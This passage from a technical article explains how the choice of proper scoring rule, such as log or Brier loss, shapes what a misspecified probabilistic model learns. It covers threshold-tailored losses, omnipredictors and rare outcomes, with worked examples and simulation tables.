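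These factors depend on the curve. Buja and colleagues call a loss and a curve canonical for each other when the factor is constant, and show that every strictly proper loss has its own canonical curve. For Brier loss, it is a straight line. With the logistic curve, log loss and boosting loss are convex, so any solution of the first-order condition is the optimum. The other losses in the table are not convex, so a solution may be only a local minimum.

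For log loss, the condition implies that if xⱼ is 1 for members of a category and 0 for everyone else, the average forecast within the category must equal the average true probability. The model therefore gets the average right for every category that has its own coefficient, and its errors are in how the risk varies within those categories.

For example, suppose two drugs add no risk separately but are dangerous together. The chance of a bad reaction is 1% for patients who take neither drug or only one, and 50% for those who take both. The four possible combinations are equally common. A logistic regression with an intercept and a coefficient for each drug cannot express the interaction, because each drug has to multiply the odds by the same factor whether or not the patient takes the other. Solving the first-order conditions gives these forecasts:

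| Patient takes | True risk | Log loss | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither drug | 1% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| One drug | 1% | 1.96% | 1.01% |
| Both drugs | 50% | 49.0% | 50.0% |

Under both losses the forecast is nearly right for the dangerous combination and far too low for patients who take neither drug. The Brier optimum puts almost all its error on that group, where its forecast is about a hundred times too low. This error is less than one percentage point, so it adds very little to the Brier loss. It would add much more to the log loss, so the log loss optimum reduces it by doubling the forecast for patients on one drug.

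A model with several inputs can also combine them in the wrong proportions. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) gives a worst case for linear classifiers, which predict yes or no from the sign of a weighted sum. For any nonnegative loss, there are data on which some linear classifier predicts as well as possible, but minimizing the loss gives weights in a direction almost at right angles to the correct one. The error may be much smaller on typical data, but no loss protects a restricted model from it on all data.

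### What maximum likelihood converges to

Minimizing the average log loss is the same as maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The classical theory of maximum likelihood assumes a correctly specified model. When that assumption fails, the estimate converges to the parameter setting with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. White (1982) brought the work on this case into one framework in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, and credited Berk and Huber with first studying convergence under misspecification, independently of each other.

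Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives a short informal proof. Let g be the true distribution and f the model's distribution for some setting of its parameters. As the data accumulate, the average log-likelihood of that setting approaches

E[log f(Y)] = E[log g(Y)] − KL(g ‖ f),

where the expectation is over outcomes Y drawn from g. The first term on the right does not depend on the parameters. The setting that maximizes the likelihood is therefore the one that minimizes the divergence.

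The notes apply this to the exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, whose standard deviation always equals its mean. Maximum likelihood sets the model's mean to the average of the data. If the true standard deviation is twice the mean, the fitted model will have the right mean but half the right spread, however large the sample. The usual formula for the standard error of the fitted parameter assumes that the model is correct, so it will also give half the right value. White showed that the standard statistical tests are invalid under misspecification, and he provided more general ones, along with tests for detecting misspecification.

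The parameter setting with the lowest KL divergence from the data distribution can still fit most of the data poorly. Suppose 99% of outcomes come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 1% come from one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10. The variance of the mixture is 0.99 + 1 = 1.99. Maximum likelihood matches this variance, so a single normal distribution fitted to the data has a standard deviation of 1.41, which is 41% too wide for 99% of the outcomes. Jewson warns that removing one outlier, or slightly changing the tails of the model, can change the estimates greatly, because log loss grows without limit as the density the model assigns to an observed outcome approaches zero.

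Elliott and colleagues prove a similar result for other strictly proper losses with yes-or-no outcomes. Under some technical conditions, the fitted model converges to the best model in its class, as measured by whichever loss the modeller used.

### How far apart the optima can be

Elliott and colleagues simulated four processes with a single input x to find out how much these optima differ. They fitted a logistic regression with a slope and no intercept to each process, so the model's log-odds were θx, while the true log-odds followed a curve. The last six columns of the table give the slope fitted with each loss for samples of one million, large enough to make sampling noise negligible.

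| Process | True log-odds | Range of x (uniform) | Boosting | Log | Brier | Spherical | Weight 1/c | Weight 1/(1 − c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5x + 0.2x³ | −2.5 to 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | −0.5x + 0.2x² | −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.43 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.33 | −0.64 |
| 3 | −0.5x + 0.2x³ | −1 to 4 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 4 | √x | 0 to 10 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.41 |

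In process 4, the true log-odds rise steeply at first and then level off, while the model's rise in a straight line. The two are equal where √x = θx, which is at x = 1/θ². Below that point the model's forecast is too low, and above it the forecast is too high. The crossing is at about 5.4 for log loss and 3.1 for Brier loss. These are the probabilities that y = 1 at three inputs:

| | x = 1 | x = 4 | x = 9 |
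|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |
| Boosting | 59.6% | 82.6% | 97.1% |
| Log | 60.6% | 84.8% | 98.0% |
| Brier | 63.9% | 90.7% | 99.4% |
| Spherical | 65.7% | 93.1% | 99.7% |

At x = 9, the less likely outcome has a true probability of 4.7%. The model fitted with log loss estimates 2.0%, and the one fitted with Brier loss estimates 0.6%, or about one in 170 instead of one in 21. At x = 1, where the true probability is 73%, the Brier fit is closer, at 64% compared with 61% for the log-loss fit.

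The first-order condition explains the difference. At the Brier optimum, the factor 2q(1 − q) is about 39 times as large at x = 1 as at x = 9, so errors at high x do little to limit the slope. Moving from the log fit to the Brier fit lowers the Brier regret by 0.0072 at x = 1 and raises it by only 0.0010 at x = 9. The same move lowers the log-loss regret by 0.015 nats at x = 1 and raises it by 0.045 nats at x = 9.

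Elliott and colleagues also calculated how often replacing log loss with another loss would change a user's decision. At some thresholds it hardly ever did, but at others it changed up to about 15% of decisions in process 3 and 17.5% in process 4. In process 4, a user with a threshold of 0.9 should act when x is above 4.8, but would act above 5.1 with the log fit, 3.9 with the Brier fit and 3.4 with the spherical fit. The decision is wrong for about 3% of inputs with the log fit and 10% with the Brier fit. At a threshold of 0.8, it is wrong for about 13% of inputs with the log fit and 5% with the Brier fit.

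The slopes in process 1 are almost identical, even though the model is badly wrong there. It cannot follow a curve that falls, rises and falls again as x decreases from 2.5 to −2.5. Elliott and colleagues prove that log loss, the loss with weight 1/c and every mixture of the two have the same optimum under three symmetry conditions:

- The inputs x and −x are equally common.
- The true probability at −x is one minus the true probability at x.
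- The model's forecasts have the same symmetry.

For a logistic model, the factor in the first-order condition is 1 for log loss and 1 − q for the loss with weight 1/c. Write 1 − q as ½ + (½ − q). Under the three conditions, the residual, ½ − q, and x all change sign between x and −x, so their product does too, and its average is zero. This leaves half of the log-loss condition, so the two losses have the same solution. The same argument works for the weight 1/(1 − c).

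It does not work for Brier loss, whose factor 2q(1 − q) is the same at x and −x. Brier loss agrees with log loss in the numerical results for process 1, probably because the forecasts are all moderate. With a slope of 0.22, they stay between 37% and 63%, where q(1 − q) varies by only about 7%. The two losses could give different results on a symmetric process with more extreme forecasts.

Processes 2 and 3 each break one of the symmetry conditions. In process 2, the x² term raises the true log-odds equally at x and −x. Under a symmetric loss, the resulting errors largely cancel when multiplied by x, and all four symmetric losses give nearly the same slope. The asymmetric losses weight errors on one side more heavily, so their slopes move to −0.33 and −0.64. Process 3 has the same curve as process 1 but an uneven range of inputs, and even the symmetric losses give different slopes there. Elliott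 and colleagues think real data will usually violate the symmetry conditions, but their simulations don't show how large the effect will typically be, because a model with one coefficient and no intercept is unusually rigid. In process 4, using √x as the input instead of x would remove the misspecification.

With little data, sampling noise can outweigh these differences. Elliott and colleagues repeated the exercise with only 120 observations for each fit. For each of the five other losses, they compared a model fitted with that loss (the matched model) to one fitted by maximum likelihood, and scored both by that loss. In 13 of the 20 combinations of loss and process, the matched model scored better in more than half of the simulation runs. In process 3 it scored better in 75% of runs for Brier loss and 82% for spherical loss. In process 4, where the optima for these losses are also far apart,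 it scored better in only 47% and 52%. The slopes fitted with Brier loss varied much more from sample to sample in process 4, where the middle 80% covered a range of 0.83, compared with 0.23 for log loss. Many of the forecasts in process 4 are close to 1, where the Brier factor is small, which probably leaves too few informative observations to determine the slope.

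## How to fit the loss to the decision

One way to get decisions from a restricted model is to train it once with a general loss, such as log loss, and adjust the threshold afterwards. The other is to build the harm from each kind of wrong decision into the loss, so that the model's errors fall where they matter least to that decision. If the model class contains the true probabilities η, both methods lead to the same decisions, because a user with threshold c should act whenever η is above c. With a restricted model the decisions can differ, and neither method is always better.

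### Tailoring a loss to one threshold

Tailoring means choosing a proper loss whose weight function is concentrated near the thresholds that matter. Buja and colleagues do this with the beta family. If α and β are positive, the weight function is proportional to a probability density with mean α/(α + β). To target a threshold of 0.3, they set this mean to 0.3, then raise α and β together to narrow the weight around it. With α = 3 and β = 7, for example, a logistic regression multiplies each residual by q³(1 − q)⁷. This factor peaks at 0.3, where it is about 30 times as large as at 0.7.

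If α and β keep rising, the loss approaches the cost to a single user with that threshold. This limit is no use for training, because a small change in the parameters usually changes no decisions, so the gradient is usually zero. Buja and colleagues suggest choosing the width of the weight by cross-validation, fitting the model with several widths and comparing the cost of its decisions on held-out data.

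Hand and Vinciotti proposed a version of this in 2003. They changed the fitting algorithm for logistic regression to give more weight to observations with forecasts near the threshold. Buja and colleagues showed that this amounts to minimizing a proper loss with a bell-shaped weight function centred on the threshold.

Hand and Vinciotti also invented an example in which tailoring works well. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. The true probability is the angle between the x₁ axis and the line from the origin to the point (x₁, x₂), divided by 90 degrees. Points with the same probability therefore lie on a straight line through the origin, and higher probabilities have steeper lines. The 30% line is at 27 degrees and the 70% line at 63 degrees. A logistic regression can match any one of these lines but not two, because its own lines of equal probability are always parallel.

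Buja and colleagues recreated the example with 4,000 points. With log loss, the model's 30% line was parallel to the true 50% line, which is the diagonal of the square. Swapping x₁ and x₂ turns η into 1 − η, so the log-loss optimum has to treat the two inputs as mirror images. When they tailored the loss to a threshold of 0.3, the model's 30% line came close to the true 30% line.

With the model that minimizes log loss, a user with a threshold of 0.3 decides wrongly for about 9% of inputs, and no other cut-off on the same forecasts brings this below 8%. A model with the correct 30% line makes no mistakes at that threshold. But its other lines have the same slope, so a user with a threshold of 0.7 decides wrongly for at least 15% of inputs, whatever the cut-off, compared with about 9% under the log-loss model.

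The staircase is artificial, so Buja and colleagues also tested tailoring on medical records from the Pima, a Native American people with a high rate of diabetes. Using only the two strongest predictors, blood glucose and body mass, they found that the best boundary for a threshold of 0.1 was not parallel to those for 0.5 and 0.9. The staircase showed the same pattern more strongly.

They then used all the predictors and split the 724 patients at random 400 times, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. They fitted a logistic regression with log loss on 200 of the splits and with a loss tailored to a threshold of 0.9 on the other 200. They measured the cost of the resulting decisions at several thresholds. To see how large a difference could arise by chance, they repeatedly shuffled the 400 results between the two methods. The tailored loss was clearly better at a threshold of 0.95, borderline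 at 0.90 and slightly worse at 0.50. Because all the splits reuse the same patients, the test rules out luck in the splitting but is weaker evidence of how tailoring would do on new patients.

Decision trees are usually too flexible to gain much accuracy from tailoring the loss, but Buja and colleagues found that it can make them unusually easy to read. A splitting criterion that puts more and more weight on high probabilities produces lopsided trees that separate off one high-risk group after another.

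### When moving the threshold cannot help

The staircase suggests that adjusting the threshold of a general model may not be enough. Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025), in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, prove it for a similar example. The event happens half the time. The input x₂ is uniform between 0 and 1, and x₁ is normal with standard deviation x₂. The mean of x₁ is x₂ if the event happens and −x₂ if it does not. Bayes' rule then gives

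η = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x₁/x₂)).

A user with threshold c should act when x₁ is above ½ log[c/(1 − c)] x₂. The decision boundary is a straight line through the origin, and its slope depends on c.

The best logistic regression under log loss ignores x₂. If we flip the sign of x₁ and swap the two outcomes, the distribution stays the same, so a model with coefficient w on x₂ has the same expected loss as one with −w. Since the optimum is unique, w must be zero. Changing the cut-off therefore only moves a vertical boundary left or right.

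Suppose a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm, so that c is 1/6. Compare two inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | True probability | Correct decision at c = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1 | 35% | Act |
| −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.8% | Do not act |

The model's forecast rises with x₁, so it is higher for the second input. Whatever the cut-off, a user who acts on the first input will also act on the second. Finocchiaro and colleagues show that the same failure occurs at every threshold other than one half, for any strictly proper loss that treats the two outcomes symmetrically.

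The weighted hinge loss trains a model to choose a decision without estimating probabilities. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and −1 if it does not, and the model outputs a score r between −1 and 1. The loss is (1 − c)(1 − r) when y = 1 and c(1 + r) when y = −1, where c is the probability threshold for acting. If the event has probability η, the expected loss is a straight line in r with slope c − η, so the best score is the decision itself, 1 when η is above c and −1 when it is below. This is the simplest case of what Finocchiaro and colleagues call an embedding, a piecewise linear loss built from the table of costs, which also works for more than two possible decisions.

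Minimizing an embedding provably leads to the best possible decisions if the model class contains the correct decision boundary and can approximate the jump from −1 to 1 there. The class need not contain the true probabilities, so this assumption is much weaker than correct specification. But it is still an assumption about capacity, and Finocchiaro and colleagues say it usually can't be checked in practice.

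A more common remedy is weighted log loss, which multiplies the log loss by 1 − c when the event happens and by c when it does not. It can fail even when the model class contains the correct boundary. Finocchiaro and colleagues give an example with four possible inputs and a threshold of c = 0.3. The model's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the user acts if it is positive.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Share of inputs | True probability | Score with weights (1, 1) | Score at the weighted log-loss optimum |
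|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1) | 45% | 12% | −1 | −1.15 |
| (−1, 3) | 5% | 42% | 2 | −0.07 |
| (1, 3) | 45% | 58% | 4 | 1.29 |
| (2, 1) | 5% | 88% | 3 | 1.56 |

The weights (1, 1) give the right decision for every input, but weighted log loss is minimized at about (0.677, 0.204), which gives the wrong decision for the second input. Weighted log loss still rewards accurate probabilities for a reweighted population, so the model fits the two common inputs closely and the two rare ones, including the second input, poorly.

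Finocchiaro and colleagues compared the losses on their own example and three real data sets from the public UCI repository. The tasks were to predict credit risk, student graduation, and diabetes, the last two with three possible outcomes each. The table gives the average penalty for decisions, first for log loss followed by a search for the best threshold, then for an embedding. "All data" ranges from 1,000 records for credit to about 254,000 for diabetes. The network had four layers.

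| Task | Linear model, 500 examples | Linear model, all data | Neural network, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.395 / 0.353 | 0.391 / 0.304 | 0.331 / 0.303 |
| Credit | 0.685 / 0.625 | 0.626 / 0.572 | 0.614 / 0.608 |
| Students | 0.841 / 0.792 | 0.624 / 0.584 | 0.589 / 0.574 |
| Diabetes | 0.741 / 0.716 | 0.655 / 0.675 | 0.754 / 0.652 |

The first two rows fit the theory. The embedding was better for the linear model, and replacing that model with a network closed most of the gap. On credit, the remaining gap was within the noise.

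The other two rows are less clear. With 500 examples, searching for thresholds made the three-outcome results worse than those of plain log loss, which scored 0.785 on the student data, about the same as the embedding. Finocchiaro and colleagues suspect that the search is harder with three outcomes. On the full diabetes data, log loss with a threshold search beat the embedding for the linear model. The embedding did much better for the network, but the network trained with log loss had a higher cost than the linear model even on the training data. This suggests that the network was poorly trained, not that it lacked capacity.

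### What tailoring costs

A tailored loss is harder to minimize. With the logistic curve, Buja and colleagues show that a loss in the beta family is convex in the model's score only if α and β are both between −1 and 0. Log loss is at the edge of this range, and tailoring needs positive values, which are outside it, so an optimizer may settle in a local minimum. Replacing the logistic curve with the loss's canonical curve restores convexity, but for a tailored loss that curve reaches 0 and 1 at finite scores, so the scores have to stay within a fixed interval.

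The fitted parameters may also vary more from sample to sample, since the fit relies mainly on observations with forecasts near the threshold. Buja and colleagues find that the fit is more stable when forecasts are too timid (too high below the threshold and too low above it) and less stable when they are too extreme, as in an overfitted model. They suggest shrinking every coefficient except the intercept, which makes the forecasts more timid but still lets the model match the true risk near the threshold.

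Even with plenty of data, tailoring the loss to a task may not improve the model's performance on that task. Martin and colleagues showed this with simulated financial returns, in which extreme gains and losses were much more common than under a normal distribution. Their model forecast a normal distribution whose variance depended on the previous return. They fitted it with log loss and with versions of log loss tailored to one tail. The version for the lowest 10% of returns equals log loss when the return falls in that tail. Otherwise, it is minus the logarithm of the total probability the forecast gave to returns outside the tail.

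They ran the experiment twice, once with the mean of the forecast as a free parameter and once with the mean fixed at zero. These are the average losses on 5,000 new returns:

| Model fitted for | Lowest 10%, free mean | Highest 10%, free mean | Lowest 10%, mean fixed | Highest 10%, mean fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All returns (log loss) | 0.568 | 0.574 | 0.568 | 0.574 |
| Lowest 10% | **0.520** | 0.960 | 0.565 | 0.565 |
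| Highest 10% | 0.957 | **0.513** | 0.564 | 0.570 |

When the mean was free, tailoring the loss to the lowest returns reduced the loss there by 8% but raised it by 67% for the highest returns, because the model could shift its whole distribution towards the lower tail. When the mean was fixed, the model could not make this shift, and tailoring made almost no difference. The model fitted for the highest returns even did slightly better on the lowest returns than the model fitted for the lowest.

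Martin and colleagues say that tailoring helps only if the model is compatible enough with the data. Both versions of the model were badly misspecified, but only one had a parameter that could move error away from the region of interest. Even with that parameter, the benefit depended on how wrong the model was. When the simulated returns were close to normal, the gain in the lowest 10% shrank from 0.048 to 0.001.

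Hu and Kash studied a related choice, in which the user wants a single quantity that depends on several others. The variance, for instance, is the mean of the squared outcome minus the square of the mean outcome. One can fit a model to both means, weighting the loss for each, and then calculate the variance from the model. In most of their simulations, the estimate moved steadily in one direction as a weight increased, and setting one of the weights to zero was often best.

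A Poisson model has a single parameter, which is both its mean and its variance. If the data have a mean of 4 and a variance of 8, putting all the weight on the mean gives the model a variance of 4. Putting it all on the average square, which is 24 in the data, gives 4.42. Any mixture gives something in between, so the model's variance is closest to 8 when the mean gets no weight. Even then it is far too low, because no choice of weights adds the second parameter required to match both the mean and the variance.

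### When the threshold is uncertain

When users don't know exactly how bad each kind of error is, or when several users share one model, Buja and colleagues recommend spreading the weight over the plausible range of thresholds. Sharma considers a harder case where the designer can list several possible distributions of thresholds but doesn't know how likely each one is.

Under the k-th possibility, users' thresholds have density fₖ(t). These users' average regret is the usual integral of |t − η| between η and q, weighted by fₖ(t). If the training loss has weight function ω, and fₖ(t) is at most C times ω(t) for every t, then the users' regret is at most C times the regret under the training loss, for any model and any data. Sharma aims to choose the ω that makes C as small as possible for the worst fₖ.

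Doubling ω would halve C without changing the best model, so Sharma fixes the total weight. He also sets a minimum weight at every threshold, which keeps the loss strictly proper. He constructs the solution, which he calls the envelope loss, by taking the highest of the densities at each threshold, scaling the resulting curve by a constant, and raising it to the minimum wherever it falls below. He chooses the constant so that the total weight equals the fixed value.

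For example, suppose the thresholds are spread evenly either between 0 and ½ or between ¾ and 1, the total weight is 2 and the minimum weight is 1. The envelope loss puts weight 1.75 on the first interval, 3.5 on the second and 1 on the gap between them. Its multiplier is 8/7, or about 1.14, compared with 2 for Brier loss. A loss that combines the minimum weight with the average of the two densities has a multiplier of 1.33.

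Sharma tested the envelope loss in the same simulation he used to compare log and Brier loss, with three possible distributions of thresholds centred on 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The multiplier was 1.22 for the envelope loss, 1.60 for the averaged loss and 1.75 for Brier loss, but the fitted models' regrets did not follow this order. The regrets below are in thousandths, for whichever distribution was worst.

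| Training loss | Worst regret, correctly specified | Worst regret, misspecified | Test log loss, misspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.27 | 17.7 | 0.493 |
| Brier | 0.32 | 17.0 | 0.500 |
| Averaged | 0.32 | 17.0 | 0.501 |
| Envelope | 0.30 | 17.0 | 0.501 |

When the model was misspecified, all three alternatives did about 4% better than log loss on these decisions, but the envelope loss did no better than Brier loss. Training with log loss still gave the best test log loss, and it gave the lowest average regret when the model was correctly specified.

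The multiplier describes the worst error any model could make, and the fitted models did better. For Brier loss, the guarantee caps the worst regret at 0.044, which is 1.75 times the mean squared error of 0.0253, but the actual worst regret was 0.017. The guarantee holds for models of any capacity, but the cap is proportional to the regret it multiplies, which a restricted model cannot reduce to zero.

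No such multiplier exists for a user with one exact threshold. Suppose the true probability is h below the threshold and the forecast is h above it. The user's regret is h, while the regret under any loss with bounded weights near the threshold is proportional to h², so the ratio of the first to the second grows without limit as h shrinks. A weaker guarantee still holds, because a user's average regret at any threshold is at most the square root of the average Brier regret.

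### The case for a general loss

The same comparison of weights supports using log loss. If another loss's weight function is never more than C times 1/[c(1 − c)], its regret is at most C times the log regret, so a model with small log regret also has small regret under that loss. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function*, prove that such a C exists for every smooth proper loss that is convex in the forecast q.

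Their proof uses convexity to limit how fast the weights can grow. For q below ½, ω(q) is at most ω(½)/(2q), and for q above ½, it is at most ω(½)/[2(1 − q)]. Multiplying either limit by q(1 − q) gives at most ½ω(½), so C = ½ω(½) is valid. For Brier loss this gives C = 1, and comparing its weight function directly with that of log loss improves C to ½. The result does not cover boosting loss, because the ratio of its weight to that of log loss grows without limit near 0 and 1. Painsky and Wornell nevertheless list a constant for it. Their *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018) extends the bounds to any finite number of outcomes.

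The bound on decision regret gets looser as the user's range of thresholds narrows. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.35, decision regret is at most 2.3 times the log regret. If they are spread evenly between 0.295 and 0.305, the bound rises to 21 times the log regret.

These bounds hold for a model of any capacity, but they are most informative for a model that can get close to the truth. As its log regret approaches zero, so does every regret that the bounds cover. A restricted model's log regret stays above zero, so the bounds don't rule out another model doing much better on the user's own measure. In the earlier example with risks of 0.1%, 3.9%, 45% and 55%, the log-loss optimum merges the 45% and 55% groups. Its Brier regret is 0.00125, which is within the bound of half its log regret. The Brier optimum merges the 0.1% and 3.9% groups instead, and its Brier regret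 is 0.00018, about one-seventh as large.

#### Omnipredictors

A more ambitious idea is to train one model that serves every user as well as a model made for them. Gopalan and colleagues introduced it in *Omnipredictors* (2021). An omnipredictor is a forecasting function defined relative to a set of losses and a comparison class of simpler rules. For each loss in the set, users can convert the forecasts, without further data, into actions whose expected loss is almost as low as that of the best rule in the class. For a user with threshold c, the conversion can be as simple as acting when the forecast is above c.

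*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) restates an earlier theorem that efficient omnipredictors exist for all convex losses with bounded slope, whatever the data distribution and the comparison class. The proof relies on multicalibration, a stronger form of calibration. A multicalibrated model stays calibrated after we reweight the inputs by any function in a chosen family, for example by counting only patients over 60. Roughly, if a rule in the comparison class beat the model, the inputs on which it did so would form a group where the forecasts were off on average, which can't happen if the model is multicalibrated.

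Omnipredictors are consistent with the result of Finocchiaro and colleagues because they can lie outside the comparison class. In the staircase example, let the comparison class be every rule that divides the square with a straight line. An omnipredictor must then do almost as well as the best line at a threshold of 0.3 and the best line at 0.7. These two lines are not parallel, but the boundaries of a logistic regression in x₁ and x₂ are parallel at all thresholds, so it cannot be an accurate omnipredictor for this class. An accurate omnipredictor has to be a richer model than the rules in the class.

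*Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) makes a similar point about multiaccuracy, a weaker condition that requires the errors to average zero after each reweighting. Even for a simple family of functions, a multiaccurate model must be complex enough to capture how the true probability correlates with each function. Omniprediction is easier than achieving multiaccuracy and calibration together, so this requirement does not set a minimum size for every omnipredictor. The guarantee also compares the model only with rules in the chosen class, so if they are all poor, an omnipredictor may be poor too.

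Omnipredictors can now be trained with less data than earlier methods needed. For multicalibration, the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about eight times as many. Until recently, only methods with randomized forecasts were known to reach this rate. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) reaches it with a model that always gives the same forecast for the same input. It also gives deterministic omnipredictors that need as little data as possible.

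Capacity may be the harder requirement to meet. Finocchiaro and colleagues object that omniprediction results often assume very rich model classes, which are unrealistic for small devices or for systems that must respond extremely fast, such as advertising auctions.

#### Predicting outside the model class

Averaging several models can also produce forecasts that no single model in the class can make. For example, a weighted average of logistic regressions is usually not a logistic regression. Learning theorists call this improper learning, which is unrelated to improper losses. In *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning*, Marsden, Duchi and Valiant calculate how much it helps.

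Estimation error is the excess of a learner's expected loss over that of the best model in the class. Suppose a learner fits logistic regression with log loss and must choose a single setting of the parameters. If the truth may lie even slightly outside the class, the worst-case estimation error shrinks no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, until n is exponentially large in the product of the largest permitted input and the largest permitted coefficients. For Brier loss, the worst-case error shrinks no faster than n^(−3/4), however large n becomes.

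Averaging avoids both limits. Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm gives each parameter setting a weight that falls exponentially with its total loss so far, and forecasts the weighted average. With log loss, this is the same as Bayesian averaging. The algorithm's estimation error is at most of order (d log n)/n for any true distribution, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of examples. Increasing n from 10,000 to a million divides 1/√n by 10, but divides (log n)/n by about 67.

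This guarantee holds whatever the class's capacity, but it covers only matching the best single member, so the approximation error can remain. Marsden and colleagues show that in well-behaved problems the average concentrates on one parameter setting. With enough data, its forecasts become those of the best member of the class, including the errors caused by limited capacity.

An average of models could in principle do much better than any single one. They give an example in which the best single model has no predictive power, while a mixture of two models has zero loss. In other families, mixtures bring no benefit. The aggregating algorithm does not search for the best mixture, and they leave open how to find that mixture efficiently. The algorithm also takes a lot of computation, so in their experiments they replaced it with a weighted average of models, each fitted to a random two-thirds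 of the data.

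## How much each loss pays for rare outcomes and rare inputs

A rare outcome has a low probability given the input, like a severe reaction to a common drug. A rare input is one that seldom occurs, like a patient with an unusual genetic condition. Overall regret is an average over inputs, so an input's frequency counts the same way under every loss. The losses differ in how the regret at each input depends on the outcome's probability. Log loss therefore gives an input no extra weight just for being rare. But if a model must make the same prediction for a rare input as for common ones, an outcome that follows only the rare input becomes a rare outcome within that group, and the choice of loss matters.

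### What a model gains by learning an exception

Suppose a fraction ε of inputs always has outcome 1 and the rest always have outcome 0. If a model cannot tell the two kinds apart, its best forecast under any strictly proper loss is ε for every input, and its expected loss is L(ε, ε). A model that has learned the exception forecasts every outcome perfectly and has zero loss, so it gains the whole of L(ε, ε). For log loss, this is

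−ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) ≈ ε ln(1/ε) + ε.

The gain is ε(1 − ε) for Brier loss and 2√(ε(1 − ε)) for boosting loss.

These gains are on different scales, so we need a common yardstick. Suppose that an outcome looks like a fair coin toss to the model, but a better model could predict it perfectly. The gain from doing so is L(½, ½), which is 0.693 for log loss, 0.25 for Brier loss and 1 for boosting loss. The last two columns divide the gain from the exception by the gain from the coin. (For spherical loss, we first add 1 so that a perfect forecast has zero loss.)

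| Loss | Gain from the exception | Gain from the coin | Ratio, ε = one in a thousand | Ratio, ε = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting | 2√(ε(1 − ε)) | 1 | 0.063 | 0.002 |
| Weight 1/c | ε ln(1/ε) | 0.347 | 0.020 | 0.000040 |
| Log | ≈ ε ln(1/ε) + ε | 0.693 | 0.011 | 0.000021 |
| Brier | ε(1 − ε) | 0.25 | 0.0040 | 0.0000040 |
| Spherical | ≈ ε | 0.293 | 0.0034 | 0.0000034 |
| Weight 1/(1 − c) | ≈ ε | 0.347 | 0.0029 | 0.0000029 |

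Relative to a fair coin toss, log loss gives the exception about three times as much weight as Brier loss does at a frequency of one in a thousand, and about five times as much at one in a million. Suppose a model has room for only one more pattern. It can learn a one-in-a-million exception, or it can learn to predict a fair coin toss that occurs on ten inputs in a million. Under either loss, learning the toss gives 10 millionths of the improvement that would come from predicting a fair coin toss on every input. Learning the exception gives 21 millionths under log loss but only 4 under Brier loss, so the best model learns the exception under log loss and the toss under Brier loss.

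The logarithm comes from how log loss weights the thresholds at which people act. If the model forecasts ε for every case, people with thresholds above ε never act and miss every exceptional case. Under log loss, each tenfold range of thresholds between ε and 1 adds the same amount, 2.3ε, to the gain. When ε is one in a million, there are six such ranges, and thresholds above 0.1 account for only 16% of the gain, compared with 81% under Brier loss.

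These calculations from the definitions assume that the two patterns take up equal capacity and that the model has enough data and training to learn either one. In practice, a model may miss a one-in-a-million exception because it appears only about ten times in ten million examples.

The advantage of log loss also depends on the general pattern from which the exception departs. The next table varies the outcome probabilities, both for a group that makes up one input in a million and for all other inputs. A value of 1 means that learning to recognise the group reduces the loss as much as learning to predict a coin toss that occurs equally rarely.

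| Probability in the group | Probability elsewhere | Value under log loss | Value under Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 21 | 4 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 4 |
| 100% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0% | 10 | 1 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.0004 |

In the third row the input is rare but the outcome is common, and the two losses agree. In the last row the group has a 1% risk and everyone else has none. Separating this group from the rest is worth about 500 times as much under log loss as under Brier loss, but under both losses it is worth less than separating an equally rare group with a 50% risk.

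### Confident errors

The two-outcome Brier loss is never more than 1, so an input with frequency ε can add at most ε to the average loss, however wrong the forecast. The limit is 2ε with the general formula for many outcomes. Log loss has no upper limit. If an event given a one-in-a-million chance happens, the Brier loss is almost exactly 1, the log loss is 13.8 and the boosting loss is 1,000. Buja and colleagues show that, in general, the loss for an event that happens is unbounded when the total weight on thresholds near zero is infinite.

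But a model can avoid a very large expected log loss without learning to recognise the rare input, by forecasting a small nonzero probability for every input. In the example of the one-in-a-million exception, forecasting zero for every input gives an infinite expected loss. Forecasting one in a million gives an expected loss of about 14.8ε, of which ε comes from the ordinary inputs and 13.8ε from the exceptional ones. Even a forecast a thousand times lower raises the total only to 20.7ε. These small forecasts don't help a user who acts only above 1%, because they never get that high.

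Brier loss barely rewards a model for forecasting a rare event's true probability instead of zero. If the event has probability ε, raising the forecast from zero to ε reduces the expected loss from ε to ε − ε². When ε is one in a million, that is a reduction of one part in a million.

### Weighting the inputs

Engineers often multiply the loss on rare cases by a weight to make a model do better on them. If the weight w(x) depends only on the input, the expected loss becomes the average of w(x) L(η(x), q(x)). The best forecast at each input is still η(x), so the loss remains proper. The weights act like changing how often each input occurs, known as covariate shift. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) describes this kind of shift as "rather benign in principle", since the conditional probabilities stay the same.

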